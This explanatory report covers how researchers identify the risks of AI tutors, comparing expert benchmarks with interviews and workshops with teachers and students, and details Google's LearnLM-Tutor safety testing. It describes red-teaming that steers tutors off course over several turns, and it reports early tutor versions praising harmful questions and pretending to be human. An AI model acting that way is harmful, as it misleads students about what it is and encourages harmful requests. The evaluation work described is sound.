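# Research with teachers and learners to identify the risks of AI tutors

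## AI tutors, their risks, and two ways of finding them

An AI tutor is a computer system that helps a learner through conversation, hints, explanations or feedback. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent text. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) gives the examples of Khanmigo, from the online-learning organisation Khan Academy, and Rori, which teaches mathematics over WhatsApp. Many teachers also set up their own chatbots by writing instructions in plain language. Developers, researchers and governments have two main ways to find out how such systems might harm students and schools. They can either have specialists search for the dangers or ask the teachers and learners who use the tools.

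Evidence on the effects of generative AI in education is still limited. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers that had measured cause and effect by November 2026, up from 20 in March. Governments are making plans without waiting for more evidence. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports both researchers' warnings about the lack of evidence and the UK government's plan to give AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils.

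### A correct answer that does harm

An AI tutor can be right and still teach badly. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented exchange in which a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?" The tutor replies that x is 5 and writes out the full working. The reply is correct and polite, but the student loses the chance to put 2 into the equation, get 11 instead of 20, and discover that they can check a guess without help. According to the paper, a safe tutor would have asked the student to substitute and check.

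A harm is a bad effect on a learner, a teacher, a school or an education system. In the example, it is a skill that the student does not acquire. A risk is a possible harm, together with its likelihood and seriousness. Giving away one answer too soon does very little harm, but doing so in every homework session for a year could lead a student to fail the course. Experimental results suggest that this worry is plausible. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes students who practised with an ordinary chatbot. They did 48% better than a control group while they had it and 17% worse in an exam without it, though some of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

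Risk identification is the first step of risk assessment. People list the possible harms before anyone weighs or reduces them, so a harm missing from the list does not get weighed.

A benefit is a good effect on the same people and institutions, and its size depends on what they would have otherwise. The LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) ran an exploratory trial with 165 students in five UK secondary schools, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Students who had help from Google's LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. The trial was small, and the companies were testing their own product.

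The same tool can also help one student and do little for another. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took unaided, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

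### How experts look for risks

In expert risk assessment, specialists identify risks by consulting published lists of harms, testing model outputs and deliberately trying to make a system fail.

The best-known lists of risks cover language models in general. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published one in 2021, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues published another in 2022. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) combined the two in *Don't Forget the Teachers* as a starting point for their own research in schools. The combined list includes toxic and biased content, privacy violations, hallucinations (nonsense or unfounded statements in fluent text), malicious use, harms from treating software as a person, environmental damage, effects on jobs and existing inequalities, and the neglect of other research in favor of language models. Schools have reason to care about most of these risks.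 Harvey and colleagues also knew from informal conversations with education companies that some of them use these lists. But the combined list doesn't cover the risk that a tutor just gives a student the answer, such as "x = 5".

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Hazra and colleagues built one for tutors because existing benchmarks tested either problem-solving or general safety. They drew 11 kinds of harm, divided into 48 narrower risks, from research on learning. They took problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry and added lines from an imaginary student who wants a shortcut or just the answer. For longer conversations, they borrowed a technique from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. The student begins with a genuine problem and steers the tutor a little further off course at each turn.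 Across the models, the average teaching failure rate rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in these conversations.

That second figure is alarming, but it comes from conversations designed to provoke failure, not from ordinary homework sessions. Ten of the eleven models were open-weight models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, so the strongest tutors of late 2026 would need to be tested separately.

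### What counts as participatory research

In participatory research, the people affected help shape the questions, findings or design, as well as supplying data. *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026) is close to fully participatory. Two students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County led workshops about AI in a graduate design course, with no faculty present, and the participants wrote ten policy recommendations. One was that instructors who expect students to be open about using AI should be equally open about their own use.

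An opinion survey, by contrast, measures how common a view is, usually among views that the researcher has already written down. For example, *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) uses data from TALIS, the OECD's international teacher survey, in which teachers mark how far they agree with each of five benefits and five risks. The risks are students passing off others' work as their own, incorrect recommendations, bias, threats to student data, and unsuitable teaching methods. The list does not include the risk that students will stop thinking for themselves, so teachers who fear that most cannot record it in this question.

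Usability tests check whether people can operate a tool, so a student who gets "x = 5" in four seconds and likes the result counts as a success. Market research measures what people will pay for, and in education the buyer is often a school or district while the user is a child.

The kind of project depends on whether the participants can change something that the researchers had not already decided. The technique alone is not enough to tell, since any of these kinds of project can use interviews. Three hard cases show where the boundary is.

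Harvey and colleagues interviewed 23 educators over Zoom for 30 to 60 minutes each and paid them $50. The interviewers began by asking what concerns the educators had, so the educators could raise harms that nobody had listed. This is consultation, although on a strict reading the educators only supplied data, because the researchers wrote the questions and sorted the answers. Harvey and colleagues hoped that the interviews would prepare for co-design, in which users and developers make or revise a tool together.

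**A questionnaire to 1,000 pupils** is an opinion survey if they only tick boxes, however many take part. It moves towards participation if pupils help to write the questions or interpret the results. England's Department for Education used another format in 2025, when more than 1,000 pupils joined "distributed dialogues" in schools. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) reports that pupils in these discussions raised the idea of a "schools mode" for AI tools. Davies's organisation, Connected by Data, published the report on the dialogues.

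**A teacher who works with developers for months** clearly qualifies, provided that the teacher's views change the product. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest real case, a programming tutor called ShiffBot. A Google team designed it around one person, Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University and on YouTube. The team interviewed Shiffman and his students, observed classes, and put the tutor inside the code editor he teaches with. However, one university teacher cannot report what worries people in a primary school, and a teacher who works with developers for a long time may come to see the product as they do.

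Most research with teachers and learners on AI tutors is consultation. Seki and colleagues cite a similar finding about participatory AI in general. Consultation is still included here because it helps identify risks. A harm that a teacher mentions once, in a short interview, can go on the list regardless of how much power participants have over what happens next.

### Why education makes the question hard

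A tutor's output does not show whether students are learning. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Some instructors' classes got a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model that drew on their own course materials. Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, a substantial drop. Across all courses the estimated drop was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Nearly three quarters of students' requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work. A specialist reading the tutor's answers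 one at a time could find nothing wrong with them and would not see that students with access were taking less part in the course's online activities.

Many users are children, which makes the risks more serious and the research harder. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister cited high-profile cases that had alerted the world to a possible link between conversational AI and self-harm. Yet much of the research relies on adults. Seki and colleagues worked with graduate students, and the learners in Google's workshops were mainly at university. Adults can describe their memories of school, but they did not have AI tutors when they were there.

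Finally, the effect of an AI tutor depends partly on decisions by teachers that its developer never sees. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona district where 6,000 middle schoolers had access to a mathematics tutor called Goblins. Some teachers assigned it to whole classes, and others did not use it at all. Students who used it more scored higher at the end of the year, although this may be because they were more motivated.

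Teachers' instructions also determine what counts as a failure. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 conversations between chatbots set up by higher-education teachers and their intended users, mostly students. The chatbots skipped a step that the teacher had required in 53.8% of conversations and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. Without the teacher's instructions, an assessor could have caught the incorrect content but not the skipped steps. All the users were adults, and only 8 of the 35 chatbots were mainly for helping people learn, so the percentages may not carry over to tutors in schools. The school teachers in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) faced a related burden, because they wrote the instructions for their students' AI conversations and still had to read the transcripts afterwards.

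### The claim and its premises

The case for asking teachers and learners rests on the claim that they know of risks that experts miss. Three premises must hold for this claim to be true and to matter.

1. Teachers and learners have knowledge that experts lack.
2. Research can draw that knowledge out.
3. The knowledge alters the list of risks.

Every general list of risks includes privacy, usually as the danger that a system will expose personal information. Two educators interviewed by Harvey and colleagues feared instead that a student might confide abuse to a chatbot and no adult able to step in would hear of it. They had not seen this happen, but their worry draws on their knowledge of how schools find out about abuse.

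People close to the classroom can still be wrong, however. The two educators in *Beyond Perspectives* (2026), a study based on their conversations with each other and with a student, had classroom evidence for their belief that students often copied AI-generated code without learning from it. The student agreed that AI saved effort but described learning more after getting the answer, and the educators revised their view. The study is too small to establish which account is more typical, but it shows that teachers' and learners' knowledge can conflict. Both groups may also miss some harms, since a student who receives "x = 5" from an AI tutor has no obvious reason to complain.

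It is hard to get people to share what they know when the truth could get them into trouble. Seki and colleagues found that students in the workshops without faculty gradually disclosed more about their use of AI, including uses that broke course rules. The students might have told a lecturer much less.

The premise about the list is the hardest to check, because experts and participants often work on the same problem at the same time. This happened with England's safety standards for AI products in schools. According to the timeline in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026), work began in 2024 with a literature review, expert interviews and meetings with technology companies, and the first version followed in January 2025. Later that year the department held more expert interviews, reviewed more literature and ran the pupil dialogues. In January 2026 it published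 an update with new sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Under the updated standards, products should not give final answers by default, which Davies connects to the pupils' "schools mode". The two match, but the experts may have recommended the same thing.

Expert lists also improve. *SafeTutors* lists 48 risks, including dependence on AI and emotional attachment to it, so a student who raised either in 2026 would be confirming a risk that experts had already listed. None of the 48 risks is about the teacher's own workload or control over the classroom.

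## How teachers and learners are asked, and how their answers become a list of risks

Researchers mainly use six methods to learn what teachers and students know about the risks of AI tutors: interviews, prototype sessions, co-design, classroom observation, speculative design and premortems. The harms participants mention depend partly on whether they are responding to a question, a tool, a lesson or an imagined future.

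### Interviews and the order of questions

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher has a list of topics but can follow up on anything the participant mentions. If a teacher says that a tutor "didn't work out", the researcher can ask what happened in the lesson, who had trouble and what the teacher did about it. Interviews are therefore good for finding harms that people have noticed or already worry about, but bad for finding harms that build up too slowly for anyone in the classroom to notice. Participants may also keep quiet about rules they have broken.

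The order of questions matters because a question can put an idea into someone's head. If the interviewer begins with "Are you worried about privacy?", a teacher who has never thought about it might say yes, and the researcher won't know whether the teacher would have mentioned it unprompted. An open question, such as "What concerns do you have, if any?", shows what is already on the teacher's mind, but only if it comes first.

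Harvey and colleagues followed their open question with prompts about harms from the general lists, skipping any that the educator had already raised. The prompt about inequality gave the example that students from different backgrounds may not be equally equipped to use AI tools, and educators showed little concern about this. Yet several educators raised other worries about AI and inequality without a prompt. If the researchers had asked only about their own example, they might have concluded that inequality did not bother teachers much.

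Prompts are still useful. Nobody raised privacy unprompted until the sixth educator interview, although earlier educators discussed it when asked. People may leave out a harm because they take it for granted or think it is someone else's job to prevent it, so if they don't mention a harm when asked an open question, that is weak evidence that it is absent.

### Prototypes, co-design and observation

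Some concerns only occur to people once they have used a tool. In a Wizard of Oz session, a person plays the part of the AI, usually without the participants' knowledge, so developers can test a tutor before building it. Jurenka and colleagues held such sessions with three adults who were learning Python.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) used the method to study how much it matters who students think is helping them. Each of 27 computer science students had two text sessions of about half an hour, in which they explained in plain English what short pieces of code do. They believed that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same researcher played both. To explain the AI's slow replies, the team claimed to have delayed them so that students had time to think.

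In interviews afterwards, eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. Five had felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor, and one said that an AI would not judge their mistakes. Three students were discouraged when a tutor offered them the answer late in a session. One took the offer to mean that they were nowhere near a solution and should give up. An expert would probably object to the offer because it cuts the student's practice short, and might not think of what it implies about the student's ability.

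But the person behind the screen can distort the results. The tutor in Vu and colleagues' study knew which role they were playing for the first ten students, then worried that this might affect the tutoring. The team hid the role from the tutor for the remaining students, and the chat logs showed no clear difference before and after the change. The team did not check whether students believed the cover story, and several remarked that the "human" seemed like an AI. A human tutor also doesn't make a language model's typical mistakes, so participants can't report them. And a half-hour first meeting cannot show whether a student comes to depend on a tutor over a year.

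A person can stand in for part of the system without deceiving anyone. In *Concept Catalyst* (2026), teachers told a researcher what to enter in a mock-up of a planning tool. The researcher then pasted the generated learning supports into the mock-up for the teachers to edit and criticise.

Participants in co-design also need some experience with the tool first. In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), students solved problems in groups with and without an AI peer before designing how such a peer should behave.

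Co-design that includes trials in real lessons tends to bring out practical faults. Leanlab's *Humans in the Loop* describes work with five companies between January and August 2024, including four studies with more than 40 teachers in total. Teachers using one product waited up to an hour for it to generate content. Another teacher found the generated text far too difficult for a school where many students read below grade level. An expert could measure the text's reading level but would need to know the students to see the problem. Leanlab sells this kind of research, and each study started from a company's goals. Teachers in such a study have less opportunity to say that their school should not use a tool at all than to say that it is slow.

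In classroom observation, a researcher watches a normal lesson and takes notes or records it. This can reveal problems that nobody would think to mention in an interview, such as a teacher spending ten minutes of every lesson helping students log in. It is less useful for tutors that students use alone at home. It also misses rare events, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. An observer can see that a student has stopped writing but has to ask why.

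### Imagined futures and imagined failures

In speculative design, participants imagine a future situation with tools that do not exist yet and work out what could go wrong or right. In Google's workshops, for example, small groups invented a learner with various difficulties and discussed how AI and social factors could ease or worsen those difficulties. The exercise is well suited to identifying changes in how people treat one another, such as a teacher starting to rely on a tutor's reports about students instead of talking to them. It provides little evidence of how likely such changes are. Participants also base what they imagine on products they know, so they may overlook new dangers.

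In a premortem, the organiser asks the group to imagine that the project has already failed, and each person gives plausible reasons. With an AI tutor, the organiser might say, "It is next June, and the school has cancelled the contract. What happened?" This makes it acceptable for people to criticise a plan that their colleagues like, and it tends to reveal problems of training, timing, money and trust.

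Evidence for premortems is thin, according to *The premortem*, a review of the technique. When the psychologist Gary Klein recommended premortems in 2007, he cited a single study from 1989. In that study, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. A longer list may contain more true causes, more false ones or both. Imagining that a project has failed also directs attention to outcomes that people would recognise as failures. A group might never think of a tutor that students love and use every day while they learn less, because that would not lead a school to cancel the contract.

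A "premortem" can also be much larger than a group exercise. Brookings' *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* uses the term for a yearlong study with interviews, a literature review and an expert panel.

### The Student-AI Teaming workshops

The US National Institute for Student-AI Teaming develops AI that supports group work in classrooms. In July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it held a five-day online workshop with 30 high-school-age participants from California, Colorado and Oklahoma. Chang, Philip and colleagues (2022) report in *Engaging Youth in Envisioning Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* that nearly all were young people of color and that each received $300. They had applied to take part, and many wanted to meet others interested in AI, so they were probably keener on the subject than most students.

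The first two days covered how AI systems learn from data and how they can pick up biases from society. On the third day, small groups described ideal collaboration, compared it with their own classrooms and discussed how AI might help close the gap. On the fourth, they filled in a worksheet about an AI they had proposed, describing what it would look like in a classroom, what it would do, what it would need to work out about the students, and what data it would need for that. For each part, they were also asked what they did not want.

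On the last day, the participants did improvised theatre adapted from the Brazilian director Augusto Boal's Theatre of the Oppressed. They wrote scenes of group work that included an AI assistant. Others then stepped in to play the assistant and tried different ways for it to behave.

Most of the participants' hopes involved other people. They wanted AI to introduce them to classmates with shared interests, an idea one participant compared to Tinder. They also imagined AIs that would call out microaggressions, help struggling students find time for homework, or encourage people to recognise each other's expertise. They wanted to adapt the AI to themselves but disagreed about how. One participant would have enjoyed an AI that knew her culture and spoke like her friends, while another found the idea frightening because the AI might not be secure.

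After a year of remote learning, they also worried that AI could leave them with even less human contact. One feared that students would just be helping the AI improve. Others objected to an AI that would "snitch" on private conversations, and two predicted that someone would smack a device that snitched or was bossy.

One of the most common proposals was an AI to keep disruptive students on task. The participants who suggested it mostly had other students in mind. When facilitators asked whether they would want it for themselves, they said they would find it intrusive. Chang and colleagues warn that a product focus group without this kind of follow-up could easily give the wrong idea of what students want. It could also miss risks, since people may not notice that a tool is intrusive until they imagine it watching them.

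Chang, Tissenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Co-designing AI with Youth Partners*, reanalysed the same workshop for privacy. They used the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the expectations of the setting. Those expectations cover who sends the information, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms they share it. For example, a student might happily ask an AI a question knowing that the teacher will see it, but ask the same question elsewhere expecting that the teacher won't see it.

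Participants also changed their minds about what they would accept as they talked. One group began by refusing to let a classroom AI collect personal data from outside school. During the 45-minute discussion, one member decided that the AI could know if he was late for health reasons, and another uneasily considered what the school already knew about her therapy. A survey taken at the start would have recorded the group's refusal but missed these changes.

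The 2025 analysis led to a redesign of the Community Builder (CoBi), a tool that gives students feedback on how well they keep to agreements about group work. In the original design, teachers would see results and sample quotations from individual groups. But students sometimes build friendships by complaining about the teacher, and they would not expect the teacher to read those complaints. In the new design, teachers see scores only for the whole class, and students approve quotations before anyone shares them with the class. Chang and colleagues admit that the new design is less useful for teaching.

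The change fits what the students said, but the researchers had a large part in it. They chose the privacy theory, turned the findings into five questions for designers, and added one of the questions themselves. They had not yet asked students in classrooms whether the revised rules were right. Besides changing the tool, they planned teacher training and lessons about CoBi to change the conditions that made students want privacy, partly in the hope that students would become willing to share more data.

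The institute's researchers had already tried a different method in April 2022. *Co-design Partners as Transformative Learners* (Chang, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes three days in person at the University of California, Berkeley, with 15 high-school-age participants, all people of color. The facilitators first took the participants to a student house where more than 70 residents make their own rules. The next day, the participants built models of ideal places for working together out of popsicle sticks, feathers and toys. The facilitators explained AI only after these activities, and experts discussed which of the imagined tools might be feasible.

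Ideas about policing came up again, but one group changed them. The group had invented a fence that lit up when someone used hurtful language, and its members first assumed that someone would have to enforce the rules. One participant objected that a place where people record each other and someone enforces all the rules would not be safe. The group then decided that the people using the device should set its rules. The researchers trace this idea to the visit to the house.

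On the third day, the facilitators asked how the inventions would work in the participants' own schools. Many participants again wanted help with homework and tests, and one predicted that an AI study buddy would be in more demand than the fence. Participants also said that school administrators ignored harassment, a problem that had little to do with AI. In a video for administrators, one group recommended the fence for resolving conflicts but insisted that some behaviour needs consequences.

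It is hard to know how much of this came from the new method, because the group was also smaller, the workshop was in person, and six participants already knew the facilitators. The facilitators also argued for the students' more imaginative ideas. When a participant doubted that a device for sharing dreams belonged in a school, a facilitator replied that dreams help with homework. *Expansive Participatory AI* (2022), a short account of the method, likewise describes participants who planned a classroom for both dreaming and work after facilitators encouraged them. Encouragement can help young people say things that school has taught them to keep to themselves, but it can also lead them towards answers that the adults prefer.

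### From transcripts to a list

Researchers usually analyze recordings of the interviews or workshops using thematic analysis. They transcribe what people said and attach a short label, or code, to each relevant passage. Some codes come from an existing list or theory, and others from the transcripts. The researchers then merge overlapping codes into broader themes, go back through the transcripts with the revised codes, and ask other researchers to check the result.

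In the study by Harvey and colleagues, the first author started with codes for the harms that the interviewers asked about, then read all the transcripts and noted any further harms that participants had raised. The first author then grouped related harms, discussed the groups with the co-authors, and read every transcript again. For each harm, the codes recorded whether the participant or the interviewer had raised it, how concerned the participant was, what experience they had of it, and what they did or planned to do about it.

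Even a simple code can depend on interpretation. Harvey and colleagues sorted concern into "higher" and "lower", but most participants did not state a level, so the researchers inferred it from how the harm affected the person's use of AI. They judged a teacher who would "just work around" biased output to be less concerned than one who cited it as a reason for not using ChatGPT much in class. This inference is reasonable, but a worried teacher with no choice about the software might also work around the bias.

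Merging codes makes a long list readable but can hide differences. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of teachers setting up chatbots, the researchers grouped comments from about 12 teachers into one theme covering teacher control, student agency and trustworthy use. The theme includes both the worry that a chatbot will do students' work for them and the worry that it will state falsehoods. A risk list should separate these worries, because a tutor that makes no factual mistakes can still do students' homework for them.

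Checks by other researchers vary in strength. Two people who code the same transcripts separately and compare the results can find passages that one of them misread or missed. A colleague who sees only the finished themes can question the groupings but cannot spot a missing remark. In Vu and colleagues' study, the only coder of the interviews was the researcher who had played both tutors. That researcher understood what the students were referring to but was also judging comments about his or her own tutoring. The interviewer saw the codes and could clarify the context.

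Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, when further interviews bring up no new themes. Harvey and colleagues defined it as five interviews in a row in which nobody raised a new harm unprompted. Educators raised almost all the harms in the first four interviews. The sixth educator added privacy, and the eighteenth was the first to raise toxic or biased content without a prompt. The next five educators added nothing new, so the researchers stopped at 23 interviews.

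But the seventh to eleventh interviews had also brought up nothing new. If the researchers had applied their rule strictly and stopped there, they would have reported that no educator raised toxic or biased content unprompted. A small group can also reach saturation quickly. When the researchers interviewed people at six education technology companies, the first named every harm that any of them would mention, so the next five satisfied the rule. Harvey and colleagues consider six companies too few to represent the market.

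Saturation therefore applies only to the sample interviewed and the questions asked. Of the 23 educators, 22 had used a language model, and 14 had a positive opinion of the technology. Teachers who refuse to use it might have named other harms. The interviews ended in February 2024, and the same teachers might also name other harms after two more years of experience.

More interviews cannot reveal a harm that nobody in the sample can know about. Researchers found the fall in grades at the University of Maryland only by comparing classes that had the tutor with classes that did not. A student with the tutor could have reported a bad grade, but not what the grade would have been without it.

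### A worked example

In an invented example, a mathematics teacher tells an interviewer, "I make them write out every line. The tutor skips two lines and tells them well done, and then I'm the picky one when I take marks off."

| Step | What the analyst writes | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Tutor's standards differ from the teacher's | "Loss of teacher authority" would fit the remark as well |
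| Harm statement | Students get used to leaving out working and lose marks in exams | The teacher complained about seeming picky and did not mention exams |
| People affected | Students who practise with the tutor at home | The teacher did not say which students or where they used it |
| Cause | The tutor has no access to the teacher's marking rules | This is a guess, as students may have asked for short answers |
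| Evidence needed | Tutor transcripts and marked tests, compared with the tests of similar students who do not use the tutor | The analyst decides how many lost marks would matter |
| Possible mitigation | Let teachers enter their marking rules | This helps only if the guess about the cause is right |

An analyst who chose "loss of teacher authority" would write a different entry. The harm would be that students take the tutor's word over the teacher's, and the person affected would be the teacher. Marked tests would provide little evidence of this, so the researchers would need to watch lessons or interview students. The mitigation might be a message from the tutor that the teacher's rules take priority.

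The remark supports both entries, so a careful analyst would keep both and mark what the teacher did not say. The analyst could also show the entries to the teacher and ask which is closer to what they meant.

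## LearnLM-Tutor: from workshops to safety tests

In 2024, Google published a report on LearnLM-Tutor, an AI tutor it had developed partly through workshops, interviews and trials with teachers and learners. The report also describes the risks Google considered, the rules it set for the tutor and the results of its safety tests, so readers can check how many of the participants' worries the tests covered.

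The tutor is out of date. Google made it by fine-tuning Gemini 1.0, or training the existing language model further on selected examples. It handled only English text. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models.

### Two workshops in the UK

Jurenka and colleagues held one workshop with 60 learners, mostly university students from a range of subjects, and another with 34 educators, mainly secondary school teachers of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They chose these groups for practical reasons.

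Participants worked in groups of five to eight. In a "grounding" exercise, they discussed their own experience of learning or teaching, including what they found difficult and how they used generative AI. They then did the speculative exercise about an invented learner. Each group wrote its thoughts on worksheets and shared the main ones with everyone. The organisers tried to make room for people who opposed AI in education altogether. Afterwards, two researchers separately coded the participants' notes and met to agree on themes. This method could easily have missed worries that participants voiced but nobody wrote down.

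The learners struggled to manage their time, felt overloaded, and lost motivation when material seemed irrelevant to them. The educators struggled to give each student enough attention and feedback. Both groups valued personal tutoring and already saw uses for AI, such as writing practice questions and summarising material. They also complained that AI tutors, like human ones, often don't know the details of a particular syllabus or exam board.

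The learners and educators differed most over AI's faults. The learners were often heavy users of generative AI who knew its limits and were happy to work around them. They found it easier to ask an AI tutor for clarification than a human one because they were less afraid of being judged. The educators worried about hallucinations, cheating, and "wall-of-text" answers that overload students and ignore their level. They also warned that learners could come to depend on AI and lose their autonomy. But when the researchers asked whether they felt threatened by AI, they said teaching would always need people and AI could give them more time with students.

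Teachers may notice risks that learners dismiss, but this difference could also come from the age of the students each group had in mind. The learners were mostly at university, while the educators mostly taught in secondary schools. A university student who catches a chatbot's mistakes may reasonably worry less about them than a teacher of 13-year-olds. The workshops cannot show which explanation is right.

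Google DeepMind had also discussed AI and lifelong learning with policymakers, practitioners and learners at a roundtable in May 2023. *The shifting landscape of learning and AI* (Tombazzi and Lai, 2023) lists questions for that event, including where people should try not to adopt AI. That question invites participants to reject a use of AI more directly than a discussion of how AI might help or harm one invented learner does.

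### Smaller studies with learners and teachers

The three adults in the Wizard of Oz sessions were taking an online Python course out of interest. In interviews, they told Jurenka and colleagues that the course relied on knowledge they did not have, that explanations skipped steps, and that they found it hard to concentrate on long videos without exercises. The tools they used showed them that their code was wrong but not how to find out why. They wanted an encouraging tutor that used the same course materials, wrote short messages and checked their knowledge often. They did not want it to give too much away, because they took pride in working things out.

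The researchers also interviewed six teachers and academics who specialised in AI and the science of learning. Such people are closer to experts than to ordinary classroom teachers. From these conversations, the researchers drew six principles for any tutor, human or AI:

- Do not give away solutions too early.
- Make explanations easy to understand.
- Be encouraging, and treat mistakes as chances to learn.
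- Notice when learners are struggling and check in with them.
- Ask questions to find out what learners do and do not understand.
- Explain step by step.

A Google team designed the programming tutor ShiffBot around Daniel Shiffman, using an approach called "start with one", in which designers try to make something useful for one person and that person's community before they generalise. Shiffman wanted the tutor tied closely to his own materials, so the team had ShiffBot search his video lectures for relevant passages and send students to them instead of just answering. They also made it imitate his encouraging style. Their principles included making the tutor a safe place for mistakes, giving it access to the student's code and error messages, and accepting that it would sometimes be wrong.

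Shiffman's students told the researchers that ShiffBot helped. One liked that it "doesn't just give the answer", and another said it encouraged them to practise explaining their thinking. The comments Jurenka and colleagues quote are all favourable, so they are more useful for deciding what to preserve than for identifying what could go wrong. The researchers adopted ShiffBot's principles for LearnLM-Tutor but did not copy Shiffman's personality or teaching style.

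### The trial at Arizona State University

Google then made LearnLM-Tutor available to students in an introductory programming course through a browser extension called HallMate. The course was part of Study Hall, a programme run by Arizona State University with YouTube and the education channel Crash Course. Study Hall lets anyone work towards college credit, and its learners range in age from 14 to 72. When students watched a lecture, HallMate drew on the transcript. At other times it drew on general course materials and could help with homework or planning.

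Of the 113 students who signed up, 74 used HallMate. The researchers interviewed ten who had used it actively. Eight used it to write, understand or fix code. Nine preferred it to other kinds of help, mainly because it replied at once, and three of those nine also liked its anonymity.

The interviews also revealed problems that the workshops could only anticipate. Five students felt they had to check HallMate's answers or could not trust them. Three doubted they could keep learning to code without it, although one of these said they would have given up on the course sooner if they had not had it. One student reported a deep emotional engagement with the tool. Another described reaching the point of giving up and then asking HallMate what was wrong with a problem. The tool can therefore help students stay in a course while leaving them unsure they could cope without it. The researchers did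 not interview any of the 39 students who signed up but never used HallMate, or any who tried it and stopped. These students might have named other problems.

Researchers also met the course's teaching staff every week. Based on the interviews and these meetings, they planned to improve HallMate's teaching and its use of course materials, help students who were new to chatbots, and add safeguards for students who say they are in distress. The teaching staff also wanted HallMate to respond to quiz questions with resources or an outline of the code.

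### From risks to tests

Google turned its concerns about the tutor into tests in four steps. The first was an impact assessment, in which it considered possible benefits and harms. Jurenka and colleagues grouped the risks into four families:

- **Bad outputs:** hallucinations, toxic or biased content, and bias in the level of teaching.
- **Changes in learners' behaviour:** loss of autonomy, persuasion and emotional dependency.
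- **Privacy and surveillance:** collecting sensitive data, and inferring or monitoring emotions.
- **Harm to educators and the education system:** cheating, greater inequality, less human contact, replacing teachers, and distracting from the worldwide shortage of teachers.

The second step was to write policies for the tutor, based on those for Gemini. They covered claims to be human, bias in teaching quality, medical and financial advice, neutrality on topics such as politics, and the use of lesson materials. For example, when the tutor repeated an opinion from a video, it had to attribute the opinion to its source and give the timestamp, rather than present it as fact.

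The third step was to reduce the risks. Teaching experts wrote exemplary conversations for the training data, and the team reviewed most of the synthetic conversations by hand. The team also fine-tuned the tutor on examples of good responses to harmful requests. The tutor was supposed to decline such requests briefly and return to the lesson, whereas a general chatbot might discuss them at some length. Products that used the tutor could add filters, warnings and a button for reporting harmful content.

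Finally, staff at Google and YouTube tested the tutor by trying to make it break the policies, both through what they asked and through the lesson materials they gave it. An automated system also searched for conversations that went wrong only after several turns. To measure a known failure, the team gathered prompts likely to provoke it, collected the tutor's responses and had another language model judge them.

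Standard safety benchmarks were of limited use. LearnLM-Tutor did much better on a test of toxic language when it had lesson materials, because it could dismiss most of the prompts as off-topic. That result is little evidence of how it would respond to a harmful question about the lesson.

### Two failures in numbers

The team reported results for five successive versions of the tutor. The table shows how often two failures occurred in tests designed to provoke them, and how much of the safety training data each version was trained on.

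| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for harmful questions | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Pretending to be human | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Safety training data | None | None | None | 90% | All |

In an example of the first failure, a student in an electronics lesson asked for help with something harmful. An early version replied, "That's a great question, I'm glad you're thinking about this!" before explaining that the question was off-topic. Jurenka and colleagues traced this praise to their training data, in which the tutor often responded warmly to questions to encourage learners to ask more. They added safety examples to the data and removed praise for off-topic questions. The rate of this failure fell sharply in the fourth version, the first trained with safety examples, which suggests that these changes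 worked.

The participants may have unintentionally contributed to the risk that the tutor would praise harmful questions. The training data had to follow the principles from the participatory studies, and both the Python learners and the interviewed educators had asked for an encouraging tutor. Encouragement that makes sense in a normal lesson can have bad effects when a question is harmful, but the participants had no way to see this before the model existed.

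The second failure matters because students may become attached to a tutor that seems human, or tell it things they should keep private. Jurenka and colleagues credit safety training with large improvements on a group of related measures. The table does not support this claim for pretending to be human, which had almost disappeared by the second version, before any safety examples were added. An earlier change in the training data is a more likely explanation. The first version learned only from chats between human tutors and learners, and some of those tutors talked about their own lives. The second version also learned from conversations in which AI played both parts.

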